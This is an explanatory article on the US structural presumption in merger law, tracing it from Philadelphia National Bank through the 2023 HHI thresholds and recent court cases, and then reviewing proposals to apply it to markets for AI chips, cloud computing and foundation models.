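# The structural presumption in US merger law and proposals to apply it to AI markets

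## The 1963 rule and how courts weakened it

Under the structural presumption, a rule of US merger law, courts presume a merger unlawful if it would give one firm a very large share of a market and make that market significantly more concentrated. The merging firms then have to show why the figures are misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court established the rule in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a case about two city banks. Courts began to loosen it in the 1970s, and the federal government restated it with stricter thresholds in 2023. Some reformers now want to apply it, or a stronger rule, to mergers in artificial intelligence and cloud computing.

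### Section 7 and the relevant market

The rule is based on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914 and broadened in 1950. Section 7 forbids one company from buying another where the result "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. Courts have relied almost entirely on the first half of that phrase, and they derived the presumption from it. Lande, Newman and Slaughter (2025) argue that the second half separately bars any merger that may move a market appreciably towards monopoly.

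The words "may be" set how likely harm must be for a court to block a merger. The Senate committee that reported the 1950 amendment wrote that the section would reach "the reasonable probability" of harm and not "the mere possibility", a passage the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Federal Trade Commission v. H.J. Heinz Co* (2001). A plaintiff therefore does not have to prove that prices will certainly rise. But a merger trial is usually about something that has not happened yet, and if the evidence is thin, one side has to bear the risk of a wrong prediction. A presumption determines, at least initially, which side bears that risk.

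A court must define the relevant market before it can measure a firm's share of it. Morton and Xu (2026) describe market definition as drawing boundaries around the relevant products or services, so that a court can judge whether competition has suffered or is likely to. A market is defined by the products buyers can switch between and the geographic area within which they can switch. The definition can affect the outcome. In a 1956 monopoly case, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether other wrappings could substitute for cellophane. Du Pont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than a fifth of all flexible wrapping. The Court chose the wider market, and du Pont won.

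Since the 1980s the agencies have used a more exact method to define markets, the hypothetical monopolist test. The analyst starts with a candidate group of products and asks whether a single firm selling all of them would make more money by raising the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5%. If the product sells for $100 and costs $60 to make, raising the price to $105 increases the profit on each sale from $40 to $45, so the increase is profitable as long as the firm keeps more than eight-ninths of its sales. If the firm would lose more than about 11% of its sales, the group is too narrow, and the analyst adds the next closest substitute and repeats the test. The first group for which the increase is profitable is a relevant market.

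The D.C. Circuit used this reasoning in *Heinz* to show that a trial judge had contradicted himself. He had found a single national market for jarred baby food, which implies that shoppers would switch brands over a small price rise, but had then accepted that two of the three main brands did not really compete with each other.

### Two banks in Philadelphia

In November 1960 the boards of the Philadelphia National Bank and the Girard Trust Corn Exchange Bank agreed to combine. They were the second and third largest of the 42 commercial banks in Philadelphia and its three neighbouring counties. In 1947 the area had 108. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Attorney General all advised that the merger would substantially lessen competition. The Comptroller of the Currency approved it anyway. The government sued, lost at trial and appealed.

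The U.S. Supreme Court defined the product market as commercial banking as a whole, meaning the bundle of loans, accounts and services that such banks offer. One witness had testified that some local commercial banks paid 3% on savings while a mutual savings bank paid 3.5%, and that he knew of nobody in Philadelphia who would cross Broad Street for the difference. The geographic market was harder to define, because large borrowers could go to New York for a loan while very small ones might look only in their own neighborhood. The Court settled on the four counties as a "workable compromise", partly because state law let Philadelphia banks open branches there.

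On the raw figures, the merged bank would have held 36% of the area's bank assets and deposits and 34% of its loans. The Court lowered this to "at least 30%" to allow for business not included in the figures. The combined share of the two leading banks would have risen from about 44% to 59%. The Court called this 15-point rise an increase of more than 33% because it measured the change relative to the original 44%.

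Justice William Brennan wrote that the rule applies to a merger that both "produces a firm controlling an undue percentage share of the relevant market" and brings "a significant increase in the concentration of firms in that market". He called such a merger "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially" that a judge must block it unless there is "evidence clearly showing" that harm is unlikely. Brennan set no numerical threshold for either condition. He declined to name the smallest share that would count as undue, saying only that 30% was enough and that a share below 30% did not make a merger safe.

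Brennan gave two reasons for relying on two figures instead of a full inquiry. Congress had acted in 1950 out of fear of rising concentration across the American economy, and most economists, he wrote, agreed that competition is likely to be greatest where there are many sellers and none has a significant market share. He cited several proposed thresholds. Kaysen and Turner wanted to treat a 20% share as unlawful on its face, Stigler would have presumed against any acquisition that left the buyer with 20%, and Markham mentioned 25%. Bok preferred to look at the rise in concentration and suggested 7% or 8%. By the academic standards of the day, 30% was lenient. Stigler's support for a presumption is surprising because he later became a leading figure in the Chicago School, whose members did more than anyone to discredit the rule.

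Brennan also argued on practical grounds that courts should simplify the test where they can without defeating the statute's purpose, because the economic data in merger cases are "both complex and elusive" and businesses need to know in advance what they may do.

The banks did not qualify for the exception for clear contrary evidence. Their officers had testified that competition was vigorous and would stay so, but the Court gave this little weight because the witnesses offered no concrete reasons. The 40 other banks that unhappy customers could still turn to did not change the outcome either. Only one new bank had opened in the area in ten years, and by the end of that period it had a third of 1% of deposits.

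The banks also argued that a larger bank could compete with New York banks for very large loans. Brennan replied that this logic would allow every bank in Philadelphia to merge into one, since the result would still be smaller than the largest bank in New York. The banks said they needed the merger to follow their customers to the suburbs. Brennan answered that they could open branches there, because merger law favors growth from within over growth by purchase. He refused to count benefits to the city's economy in general because Congress had already chosen to preserve competition.

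Justice Harlan, in dissent, complained in a footnote that the majority had set up "a simple yardstick" to spare itself the agony of analysing economic data. Most of his opinion addressed whether Section 7 covered bank mergers at all, but only the objection in the footnote lasted.

### Measuring concentration

Adding up the shares of the two largest firms is a crude way to measure concentration, and the Court itself noticed one problem with it. Philadelphia's three largest banks together held about 59% of the business before the merger, and the two that remained would have held the same 59% after it. The Court rejected the view that concentration was therefore unchanged, because firms in an already concentrated market could then merge freely.

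The measure in use today, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), does not have this fault. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms has an HHI of 100. When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*² in the sum, so the index rises by 2*ab*. A merger of firms with 10% and 8% of a market therefore adds 2 × 10 × 8 = 160 points.

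The asset figures in the Philadelphia opinion give the two banks shares of about 21% and 15%, so the merger would have raised the HHI by some 630 points, to a little above 2,000. The Justice Department and the FTC explain how they assess mergers in their Merger Guidelines, which are persuasive but not binding in court. The guidelines have expressed concentration in HHI points since 1982, and the agencies have both raised and lowered the thresholds over that time.

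### Three steps, and where they loosened

Later courts turned Brennan's sentence into a sequence of steps. In *U.S. v. Baker Hughes, Inc.* (1990), Judge Clarence Thomas, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, set out the version that courts now use.

The challenger first presents a prima facie case, normally the share and concentration figures, and wins if the merging firms don't answer it. The firms may respond with evidence that the figures are a poor guide to the merger's effects. If they succeed, the burden of producing evidence returns to the challenger, which must offer further evidence of harm. Throughout, the challenger bears the burden of persuading the court that harm is probable. The Fifth Circuit (2008), another federal appeals court, followed the same sequence.

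Almost all of the loosening since 1963 has happened at the second step, but for the first decade the law became stricter. In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court condemned a merger of container makers with 25% of their market because this was close to the Philadelphia figure. In 1966, in *Von's Grocery*, it ordered two Los Angeles grocery chains to separate although together they had only 7.5% of local sales. The same year it ruled against a brewer with 4.49% of national beer sales, though that firm had about 24% of the market in Wisconsin. Little remained of the requirement of an undue share, since a trend towards fewer firms could take its place.

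The Supreme Court changed direction in *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974), which the government lost five to four. Justice Potter Stewart, who had dissented in the Philadelphia case and *Von's Grocery*, wrote for the majority, and Brennan was among the dissenters. The two coal producers in the case together mined 23.2% of Illinois output in 1959. Their combination had raised the share of the state's top two producers that year from 36.6% to 44.3%.

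Stewart accepted that figures like these could have been enough if there had been no other evidence. But by then coal companies sold most of their output to electric utilities under long-term contracts at prices set in advance, so a year's tonnage mainly reflected earlier contracts. A producer could compete only with coal it had not yet committed. United Electric, which General Dynamics had taken over, controlled 52 million tons of mineable reserves and had committed all but 4 million. It ranked fifth in Illinois by production and tenth by reserves.

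On a narrow reading, *General Dynamics* changed rather little. The government should have measured market shares by uncommitted reserves, but those shares would have been structural evidence too. Stewart even wrote that annual sales do predict future strength in most markets, including groceries and beer. Lower courts read the decision more broadly, as permission to consider almost anything that bears on future competition, from the acquired firm's finances to its declining market position. The decision therefore widened the range of evidence that firms can use in rebuttal.

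Thomas also lowered the amount of evidence that merging companies need to rebut the presumption. A Finnish company wanted to buy a competing maker of drilling rigs for hard-rock mines. From 1986 to 1988 the two firms had averaged 40.8% and 17.5% of US sales, and the deal took the HHI from 2,878 to 4,303. By these measures the government had a far stronger case than in Philadelphia, but it still lost. Customers had bought only 22 rigs nationwide in 1986, 43 in 1987 and 38 in 1988, so a single contract could move a seller from last place to first. The buyers were experienced and took confidential bids. Two more sellers had entered the market in 1989.

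The government argued that rebuttal requires a "clear" showing, more or less the word Brennan had used. Thomas rejected this on two grounds. One was that the Supreme Court, in several decisions from 1974 and 1975, had asked defendants only to "show" that the statistics were misleading. This argument seems weak, since he conceded that *General Dynamics* neither reaffirmed nor disavowed "clearly", and an appeals court cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

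His other, better argument was that requiring a firm to clearly disprove future harm in effect shifts the burden of persuasion to it, because the firm must then win the whole argument. Thomas replaced the fixed standard with a sliding one, under which the firms need more evidence to rebut stronger figures. He added that a heavy burden on the firms would be odd when the government can make its prima facie case so easily, with statistics alone. This last point rather assumes what was in dispute, since the Court in 1963 had deliberately made that first step easy.

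The sliding scale can also work against merging firms, as it did in *Heinz*. Heinz, with 17.4% of the US market for jarred baby food, wanted to buy Beech-Nut, which had 15.4%. Gerber had 65%. The HHI stood at 4,775, and the merger would have added 510 points. The companies argued that they would compete better with Gerber together, and the trial judge agreed, relying on a projected 43% cut in the cost of processing Beech-Nut's output. The D.C. Circuit reversed. It held that concentration that high required proof of "extraordinary efficiencies", and that a large saving on one part of manufacturing cost did not show that the firm's total costs would fall by much.

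*Heinz* did not return to the 1963 rule. The FTC was seeking a preliminary injunction, for which it needed only to raise serious questions about the merger. Even so, the court rejected its argument that the concentration figures alone entitled it to the injunction. The court also relied on the lack of any significant new entrant in decades and on the fierce competition between Heinz and Beech-Nut to be the second brand on supermarket shelves.

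### Ideas, appeals and settlements

Judges drew these views from economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, who from the 1950s onwards had attacked the belief that concentration in itself is a sign of weak competition. They argued that an industry may have few firms because the best ones grew, and that its high profits may reflect low costs rather than collusion. They also argued that the prospect of new entrants can hold prices down even where there are only two or three sellers. On this view, antitrust law exists to protect buyers, not to keep small competitors in business.

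Richard Posner, a Chicago scholar who became an appeals judge, wrote in a 1986 opinion that "the economic concept of competition" should guide courts under the Clayton Act too. Thomas quoted the passage four years later. But Posner's opinion required only an appreciable danger of collusion, not certainty.

The critique is weaker against mergers than against large firms in general. A company that buys a competitor gains its customers through the purchase, not by offering lower prices or better products, which is close to what Brennan meant about growth from within. Chicago School critics reply that the merger may itself lower costs, so the dispute becomes whether judges can tell real savings from promised ones.

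Robert Bork's book *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) did much to spread these ideas among judges. As Solicitor General, Bork was on the government's brief in *General Dynamics*, but in 2001 he was on a brief supporting Heinz.

Procedure also mattered, perhaps as much as ideas. The Expediting Act let the government appeal antitrust cases directly from the trial court to the Supreme Court, which is how the Philadelphia, *Von's Grocery* and *General Dynamics* cases got there. Congress ended most of these direct appeals at the end of 1974. Since then, merger cases have gone to the regional appeals courts, and the Supreme Court can decline to hear them. The Supreme Court's run of merger decisions ended in the mid-1970s, which left judges like Thomas to work out what remained of the rule.

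In 1976, Congress required the parties to large mergers to notify the agencies before closing. Until then, the government had often sued long after a merger closed. General Dynamics' predecessor took control of United Electric in 1959, the suit began in 1967, and the final decision came in 1974. Advance notice let the agencies object while the firms were still eager to close. Most disputes then ended with the firms dropping the deal or settling, often by selling an overlapping business. Even cases that reach court tend to end early. Robertson, the trial judge in *Heinz*, recorded that the company abandoned its plan within hours of the appeal ruling.

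Because so few merger cases reach it, the Supreme Court has not had to decide whether rebuttal evidence must still be "clear". Thomas wrote that the Court had "sharply" cut back its 1960s precedents, but he acknowledged that it had not overruled them, and it has never overruled *Philadelphia National Bank*. In *Heinz*, the D.C. Circuit quoted Brennan's two conditions, an undue market share and a significant increase in concentration, as what the government must show first.

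## The 2023 thresholds, their use in court and their accuracy

The Merger Guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in December 2023 set the numerical thresholds that Brennan left open. The agencies presume a merger unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market with an HHI above 1,800 or leaves the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. The guidelines cite *Philadelphia National Bank* for the 30% figure, but the agencies added the 100-point condition themselves. The HHI rose by far more in that case, so the Court did not have to decide how small a rise would be enough.

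Quillian and Nabili (2025) point out in *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines* that the guidelines return to older HHI thresholds.

| Guidelines | HHI after the merger | Rise in HHI | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982, upper tier | above 1,800 | 100 or more | Justice Department likely to sue |
| 1982, lower tier | 1,000 to 1,800 | more than 100 | Justice Department more likely than not to sue |
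| 1992 | above 1,800 | more than 100 | agencies presume more market power |
| 2010 | above 2,500 | more than 200 | agencies presume more market power |
| 2023, first trigger | above 1,800 | more than 100 | agencies presume the merger unlawful |
| 2023, second trigger | any level, if the merged share is above 30% | more than 100 | agencies presume the merger unlawful |

A market of four equal firms has an HHI of 2,500, and 1,800 corresponds to between five and six equal firms. A merger of two firms with 10% each adds 200 points, and a merger of two with about 7% each adds 100. Officials raised the thresholds in 2010 largely to match their own practice, because for years they had seldom challenged mergers close to the old thresholds.

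Suppose a market has six equal firms and two of them merge. Each has 16.7% of the market, so the HHI starts at about 1,667, rises by about 556 and ends at about 2,222. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies would presume this merger unlawful based on its HHI figures and, separately, on the merged firm's one-third market share. Under the 2010 guidelines, they would have looked at it closely but not presumed it harmful, because the final HHI is below 2,500.

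Suppose a firm with 28% of the market buys one with 2.1%, and fourteen equal rivals share the rest. The merged firm has 30.1%, and the index rises by about 118 points to about 1,255, far below 1,800. Only the 30% trigger applies, and it covers a large firm's purchase of a very small one in a market that is otherwise quite fragmented. The 1992 and 2010 presumptions did not cover such a merger, although it would have fallen within the lower tier of the 1982 guidelines.

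### What judges have done with the numbers

The first judges to decide merger cases after December 2023 mostly did not use the new guidelines. In *FTC v. IQVIA Holdings* (January 2024), a New York court blocked a health-data company from buying a rival in online advertising to doctors. The judge used only the 2010 guidelines because the two sides had not had a chance to argue whether the final version of the new ones changed anything.

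Later that year another New York judge did adopt the 2023 thresholds, calling them persuasive, when she blocked Tapestry, the owner of the handbag brand Coach, from buying the owner of Michael Kors. The choice of guidelines made no difference, because the FTC's economist had put the HHI after that merger at 3,646, a rise of 1,499, which exceeded both the 2023 thresholds and the earlier ones. In the Kroger and Albertsons supermarket case of December 2024, the judge found that many local markets exceeded both sets of thresholds.

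Quillian and Nabili found that in every agency case up to October 2025 in which a judge's written opinion cited the 2023 guidelines, the merger would also have met the 2010 thresholds. They attribute this to the agencies' choice of cases. Enforcers with limited staff take their strongest cases to trial, so a judge's citation of the 1,800 figure in such a case is weak evidence that the judge would block a merger with a post-merger HHI of 2,000.

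In February 2025, after the change of administration, the heads of both agencies told their staff in memos that the 2023 guidelines would stay in force, although one Republican FTC commissioner had suggested that the new administration might remove them. The guidelines were still in force that October.

Merging firms can still win in court with figures well over the thresholds. In 2024 a North Carolina judge refused to stop a hospital purchase that experts on both sides had put above the 2010 and 2023 thresholds, but the buyer dropped the deal during the appeal and the opinion no longer stands. A clearer example is the purchase of Surmodics by the private equity firm GTCR, which already owned Biocoat. Surmodics and Biocoat were the largest suppliers of a slippery coating for catheters and similar medical devices, with more than half the market between them by the FTC's count. In November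 2025 a federal judge in Chicago accepted that the FTC had made its prima facie case, but he denied the injunction because the companies had arranged to sell part of Biocoat's business to another manufacturer, and he thought the sale would preserve enough competition. Because the companies won by changing the deal, the ruling is little evidence of whether the thresholds were wrong about the original one.

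### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

In 2026 a much larger merger came to court with figures between the old and new thresholds. Paramount Skydance agreed on February 27 to buy Warner Bros. Discovery for about $110 billion. The Justice Department cleared the purchase, but twelve states led by California sued on July 13 to block it under Section 7. The California Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) counts both companies among the country's five leading film distributors and its five leading owners of basic cable networks.

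The states alleged harm in three markets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* puts the combined share of wide-release film distribution at around 27%. According to Axios's *States file lawsuit to block Paramount Skydance-Warner Bros. Discovery merger* (2026), the states alleged a combined share of more than 30% of expected blockbusters and 27% of basic cable.

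Only the merged company's share of blockbusters passes 30%, so in the other two markets the 2023 guidelines would support a presumption only through the HHI, which the alleged shares allow us to estimate roughly. After the merger, three distributors would have 75% of wide-release films and four would have 86%. If the merged company has 27%, the other two leaders together have 48% and the fourth has 11%. That gives an HHI of at least 2,000 and, on any plausible split, less than 2,500. The rise would exceed 100 points as long as the smaller of the two studios had more than 2% of the market. The same calculation for basic cable, where Disney would have about 32%, gives an HHI between 1,800 and 2,300. On the states' figures, both markets meet the 2023 thresholds but fall short of the 2010 thresholds.

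Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín temporarily blocked the Paramount-Warner Bros. merger on July 20. She relied on the Supreme Court's 1963 Philadelphia ruling, as the Daily Journal reported in *Judge grants TRO blocking Paramount-Warner Bros merger but expedites hearing* (2026), and considered only wide-release films. WNYC, in *Court ruling freezes Paramount-Warner Bros. merger for now*, quoted her as persuaded "on this combined firm market share alone" that she could presume a likely violation. That is a strong reading of the rule, because a 27% share is below the figure in both the Philadelphia ruling and the 2023 guidelines, though not below the one in the Supreme Court's 1964 container ruling.

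Her order had limited legal weight because it found only that the states had raised serious questions about the merger, not that they would win, as JURIST explained in *US federal judge freezes Paramount's Warner Bros. purchase over antitrust concerns* (2026). Paramount's expert had argued that the states' case rested on basic misunderstandings, and the company said it needed the merger to compete with much larger digital rivals. The judge was not persuaded, and in a footnote she called streaming "ancillary" to the markets in the case.

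The law professor Shubha Ghosh (2026) attacked that approach in *Why a 1963 bank case should not decide the Paramount/Warner deal*, arguing that the states had drawn their markets to produce the number they needed by leaving out streaming and YouTube, which now compete for the same evening viewing time. He also objected to reading the Philadelphia decision as barring consideration of whether two older studios might compete better with Netflix and Amazon as one company.

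His complaint about market definition is only partly convincing. The customers in the film market are movie theaters, which negotiate with distributors over how to split box-office revenue and how long a film will stay exclusive to theaters. A theater cannot switch to showing YouTube if its distributor demands a larger cut. But moviegoers can stay home, and if enough of them would do so when tickets cost more, that limits what a distributor can gain by demanding better terms from theaters. The hypothetical monopolist test would have measured this effect at trial.

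The trial, set for March 2, 2027 (Wulfsohn, *Paramount-Warner Bros Discovery antitrust trial date set*, 2026), never took place. On July 24, the companies agreed to delay the merger until a ruling on the merits or June 1, 2027, whichever came first, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (2026). Paramount had promised Warner's shareholders extra compensation of about $7 million a day if the deal had not closed by September 30, as ABC News reported in *Paramount and Warner must halt merger for at least two weeks* (2026). By the first day of trial, the total would have passed $1 billion.

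The two sides filed a settlement on September 21, in which the companies admitted no violation. Grantham-Philips (2026) described the terms in *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*. Paramount must release 30 films a year in theaters for two years and 32 a year for the next three, but it has to produce or co-produce only half of them. If it falls short, it must sell Miramax Studios and pay $30 million for each missing film into health and retirement funds for industry workers. For five years, it must also negotiate the Paramount and Warner cable channels separately, so it cannot threaten a cable company with the loss of both groups at once.

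These terms address the harms the states alleged, but they regulate the merged company's conduct and leave the higher concentration in place. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had said earlier that the states would consider only "robust" structural remedies. Paula Blizzard, a lawyer for California, told the court that the states accepted terms with an end date because the industry is changing, and that blocking the deal or forcing sales could have led to further acquisitions. A coalition of opponents called the settlement "toothless".

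Martínez-Olguín approved it on September 30, and the companies expected to close on October 6, so no appeals court reviewed her use of the presumption. Another merger suit led by state attorneys general has reached an appeals court. *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026) reported that the federal appeals court for the western states heard arguments on November 17 over a preliminary injunction against a merger of two television station owners.

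California may also change its own law. The Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust statute, does not cover mergers, and Bonta's suit against Paramount rested on the federal Section 7. Drafts prepared in 2026 would write a structural presumption into state law. If the legislature enacted thresholds, judges applying state law would have to follow them, whereas those in the federal Merger Guidelines are only persuasive authority.

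### Do the thresholds pick out harmful mergers?

A threshold can fail by covering harmless mergers or by missing harmful ones. The most direct way to measure both errors is through merger retrospectives, which compare how the prices of the merging firms' products changed after a completed deal with how the prices of similar products unaffected by the deal changed over the same period.

John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, pooled the published retrospectives in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015) and found an average price rise of about 7%. In a 2017 article on the structural presumption, he sorted the mergers by the number of significant competitors left afterwards and found that prices had risen in nearly 95% of those that left six or fewer. Six equal firms give an HHI of 1,667, which is below the 2023 threshold, so if Kwoka's figure is right, even that threshold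 is not especially strict.

Michael Vita and David Osinski, two FTC economists, questioned the figure in 2018. They objected that Kwoka's sample was small and came from a handful of industries, and that he had given rough estimates the same weight as precise ones. Selection bias also affects the harm rate. Economists tend to study mergers that looked suspicious, which raises the rate, but the agencies had already stopped or altered many of the worst deals, which lowers it.

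Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman largely avoided the first of these biases in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (2023) by studying a comprehensive set of mergers in US packaged consumer goods. Prices rose by about 1.5% on average and quantities fell by about 2.3%, though the effects varied widely between mergers. The average price increase is much smaller than Kwoka's 7%, but most of these mergers did not involve two leading firms, so the study doesn't directly contradict his result for concentrated markets. The economists also estimated that the agencies tend to challenge a merger only when they expect it to raise prices by more than 8% or 9%, and that somewhat stricter enforcement would block few beneficial mergers.

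In *Horizontal Mergers, Market Structure, and Burdens of Proof* (2018), Herbert Hovenkamp and Carl Shapiro reviewed the theory and existing evidence, without collecting new data, and concluded that both support the presumption. When a firm raises its price, some customers leave. After a merger, some of them go to a product the firm now owns, which gives it more reason to raise the price. If departing customers divide among the other sellers in proportion to market share, a fifth of those who leave one merging firm in the six-firm example go to the other. In the example of the 28% firm, fewer than 3% go to the small firm it bought, so the merger gives it little new reason to raise its own price.

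This mechanism depends on the merging firms' shares and hardly at all on how the rest of the market is divided. The amount a merger must cut costs to leave prices unchanged therefore depends on the change in HHI and not on its level, as Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston found in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (2022).

The simplest version uses the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce. Each firm's profit margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share *s* divided by ε, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If two firms with share *s* each merge, the price stays the same only if the merged firm chooses to produce as much as the two did before. It will do so only if its margin equals the sum of their margins. Its cost per unit must therefore fall by a fraction *s*/(ε − *s*), which does not depend on rivals' shares.

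With ε at 1.5, a merger that adds 100 points needs a cost saving of about 5%, and one that adds 200 needs about 7%. The merger of two of six equal firms needs 12.5%, yet the 2010 guidelines applied no presumption to it. Nocke and Whinston also tested the idea on estimates of demand for beer in US cities and again concluded that the change in HHI was the useful number and that the thresholds then in force were probably too lax.

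Nocke and Whinston's result supports the agencies' 2023 decision to cut the required change from 200 points to 100. It gives no reason to lower the required level from 2,500 to 1,800, since the level should not matter in their model, or to add a separate trigger at a 30% market share. The case for looking at the level has to rest on a danger they left out of their analysis. After a merger, the remaining firms may find it easier to follow each other's prices, openly or tacitly. Most economists think this danger grows as the number of sellers falls, but they have much less precise evidence on where it becomes serious.

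### Whether to presume at all

In their 2015 article *Philadelphia National Bank: Bad Economics, Bad Law, Good Riddance*, Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, and Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, called for abolishing the presumption. Brennan had relied on a consensus among economists that came largely from studies comparing profits across industries. Economists later abandoned that consensus, partly for the reasons the Chicago School had given, and the article argued that courts should have abandoned the presumption too. Modern economists can estimate the effects of a particular merger, so Ginsburg and Wright thought the government should have to prove those effects without the help of a presumption based on market shares.

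Steven Salop, an economist at Georgetown's law school, defended presumptions the same year in *The Evolution and Vitality of Merger Presumptions*. He treated a merger trial as a decision under uncertainty, in which a judge has to rule on limited and conflicting evidence and will sometimes be wrong. He argued that the judge should start from what is known about mergers of the same kind. In his view, market shares are useful if they change the estimated probability of harm, even if they don't prove it.

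Suppose that 70% of mergers above a threshold do harm, and that wrongly blocking a merger is as bad as wrongly allowing one. The judge should block the merger unless the firms' evidence is at least 7/3 times as likely to appear with a harmless merger as with a harmful one. If 95% do harm, which is Kwoka's figure taken at face value, the evidence must be at least 19 times as likely. This is much like the sliding scale in *Baker Hughes*, where firms need stronger rebuttal evidence when the case against the merger is stronger. If allowing a harmful merger is the worse mistake, the firms need even stronger evidence.

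Salop's argument is more convincing, at least on the economics. The studies that economists abandoned compared different industries, while retrospectives compare prices before and after actual mergers, so the failure of the cross-industry studies does not discredit retrospectives. Better tools don't remove the need for a starting point, because the two sides' experts usually disagree about what the tools show.

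But Salop's argument depends on the harm rate, which is uncertain for mergers that result in an HHI between 1,800 and 2,500. It also depends on the market defined in court being similar to the markets in the studies. A plaintiff who can choose among several plausible markets will choose one in which the shares are high, and a 30% share in a market chosen that way is weaker evidence of harm than the same share in a market with undisputed boundaries.

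## The arguments for a presumption against AI mergers

AI products depend on a chain of suppliers. A company that sells a coding assistant usually builds it on a foundation model, a large AI model that can be adapted to many uses. The model's developer often rents computers with specialized chips from a cloud provider to train and run it. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the productivity gains economists expect from AI depend largely on whether these markets stay competitive and open to new firms.

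In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, law professors Stucke and Ezrachi describe full competition as having several sellers in every layer of the supply chain, no firm active in more than one layer, and customers who can switch easily. The second condition is stricter than most economists would want, since firms in competitive industries often make their own inputs. But reformers think the AI industry is far enough from full competition that regulators should distrust acquisitions in it.

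### Why reformers expect concentration to last

The market share estimates that reformers cite are dated but high. Stucke and Ezrachi put Nvidia's share of AI accelerator chips at about 80% in 2024. Their figures for rented computing infrastructure are worldwide shares from 2021, when Amazon had 39%, Microsoft 21%, Alibaba 10%, Google 7% and Huawei 5%. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) gives a later estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the cloud market. The report was written for the Mozilla Foundation and the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies.

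An 80% share puts the HHI for chips at 6,400 or more. The 2021 cloud shares give an HHI a little above 2,100, over the 1,800 threshold in the 2023 Merger Guidelines. The two-thirds estimate is consistent with an HHI above or below that threshold. For example, a split of 31%, 25% and 11% gives roughly 1,700 to 1,850, depending on the smaller firms' shares.

The market for foundation models may become concentrated because training a model is expensive, while answering each query costs very little. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Suppose training costs $100 million and each unit of service costs $1. A developer that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $2. If two developers each train a model and split those sales equally, their average cost is $3, and an entrant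 that sells only 10 million units has an average cost of $11. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could.

Vipra and Korinek add that one model can serve many industries with small changes, that conversations with users provide data for improving it, and that computing power and skilled researchers are scarce. They expected a few firms to lead at the frontier, with intense competition among less capable models.

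Later evidence on this forecast is mixed. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading developers, though they still think economies of scale may concentrate the market. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the small Chinese firm DeepSeek matched or beat its American rivals with a fraction of their resources. The reformers' argument therefore relies on current market shares for chips but on a prediction for models.

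Reformers also worry that a firm with power in one layer can extend it to the next. A cloud provider that develops its own models can charge competing developers more for computing power or make them wait for it. Stucke and Ezrachi describe a software company that depends on a technology giant for its model, computing power and place in an app store. If the giant launches a competing product, it can cut the company off from all three. They also quote terms of service in which OpenAI barred customers from using its models' output to build competing models.

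Supporters of a presumption cite Android as a precedent. Google offered it on open terms until it ran on about three-quarters of the world's mobile devices, then imposed restrictions on phone makers and fees on app developers. Google did much of this by contract, so a merger rule would not have prevented it. An acquisition matters more when it removes a supplier or start-up that could have given customers an alternative.

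The last part of the argument is that intervening after the fact can take years. Von Thun and Hanley point out that the European Commission took seven years to decide that Google had favored its own shopping service, and that the appeals lasted until September 2024. That case was about conduct, and merger reviews are much faster, but undoing a merger after it has closed can take just as long. In 2020 the FTC sued to reverse Meta's 2012 purchase of Instagram and its 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025 because the judge found no proof that Meta still had a monopoly. Vipra and Korinek warn that a buyer can absorb a start-up's technology long before any court orders a separation.

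Many deals also close without prior review. *Antitrust Reform and Big Tech Firms* (Sykes 2023), a report for Congress, cites an FTC count of 819 deals that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 and did not have to report in advance.

The existing presumption covers only some of the acquisitions that worry reformers. If Nvidia has 80% of a market, buying a competitor with 0.7% raises the HHI by 112 points, enough to trigger the presumption. But the index does not rise when the target sells nothing in the buyer's market. Nvidia could buy a cloud provider, or a start-up with no sales, without triggering the presumption. The government could still sue under Section 7, but it would have to prove likely harm without relying on the presumption.

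### What the proposals ask for

Most proposals written specifically for AI differ from the 1963 presumption. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, rejects the presumption's method of inferring market power from a large share of a defined market. It calls this "frankly hopeless" because today's shares in AI are too low to show who controls the inputs. The essay instead proposes a new theory of harm, in which a large technology company uses its chips, data and money to occupy new markets before anyone else can. An agency would still have to prove that this had happened.

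The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* recommends structural separation, which means barring a company from owning businesses in several layers of the AI industry. This would apply even to companies that had never bought another company. The options include keeping cloud companies out of foundation models, making large technology companies sell their cloud businesses, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers.

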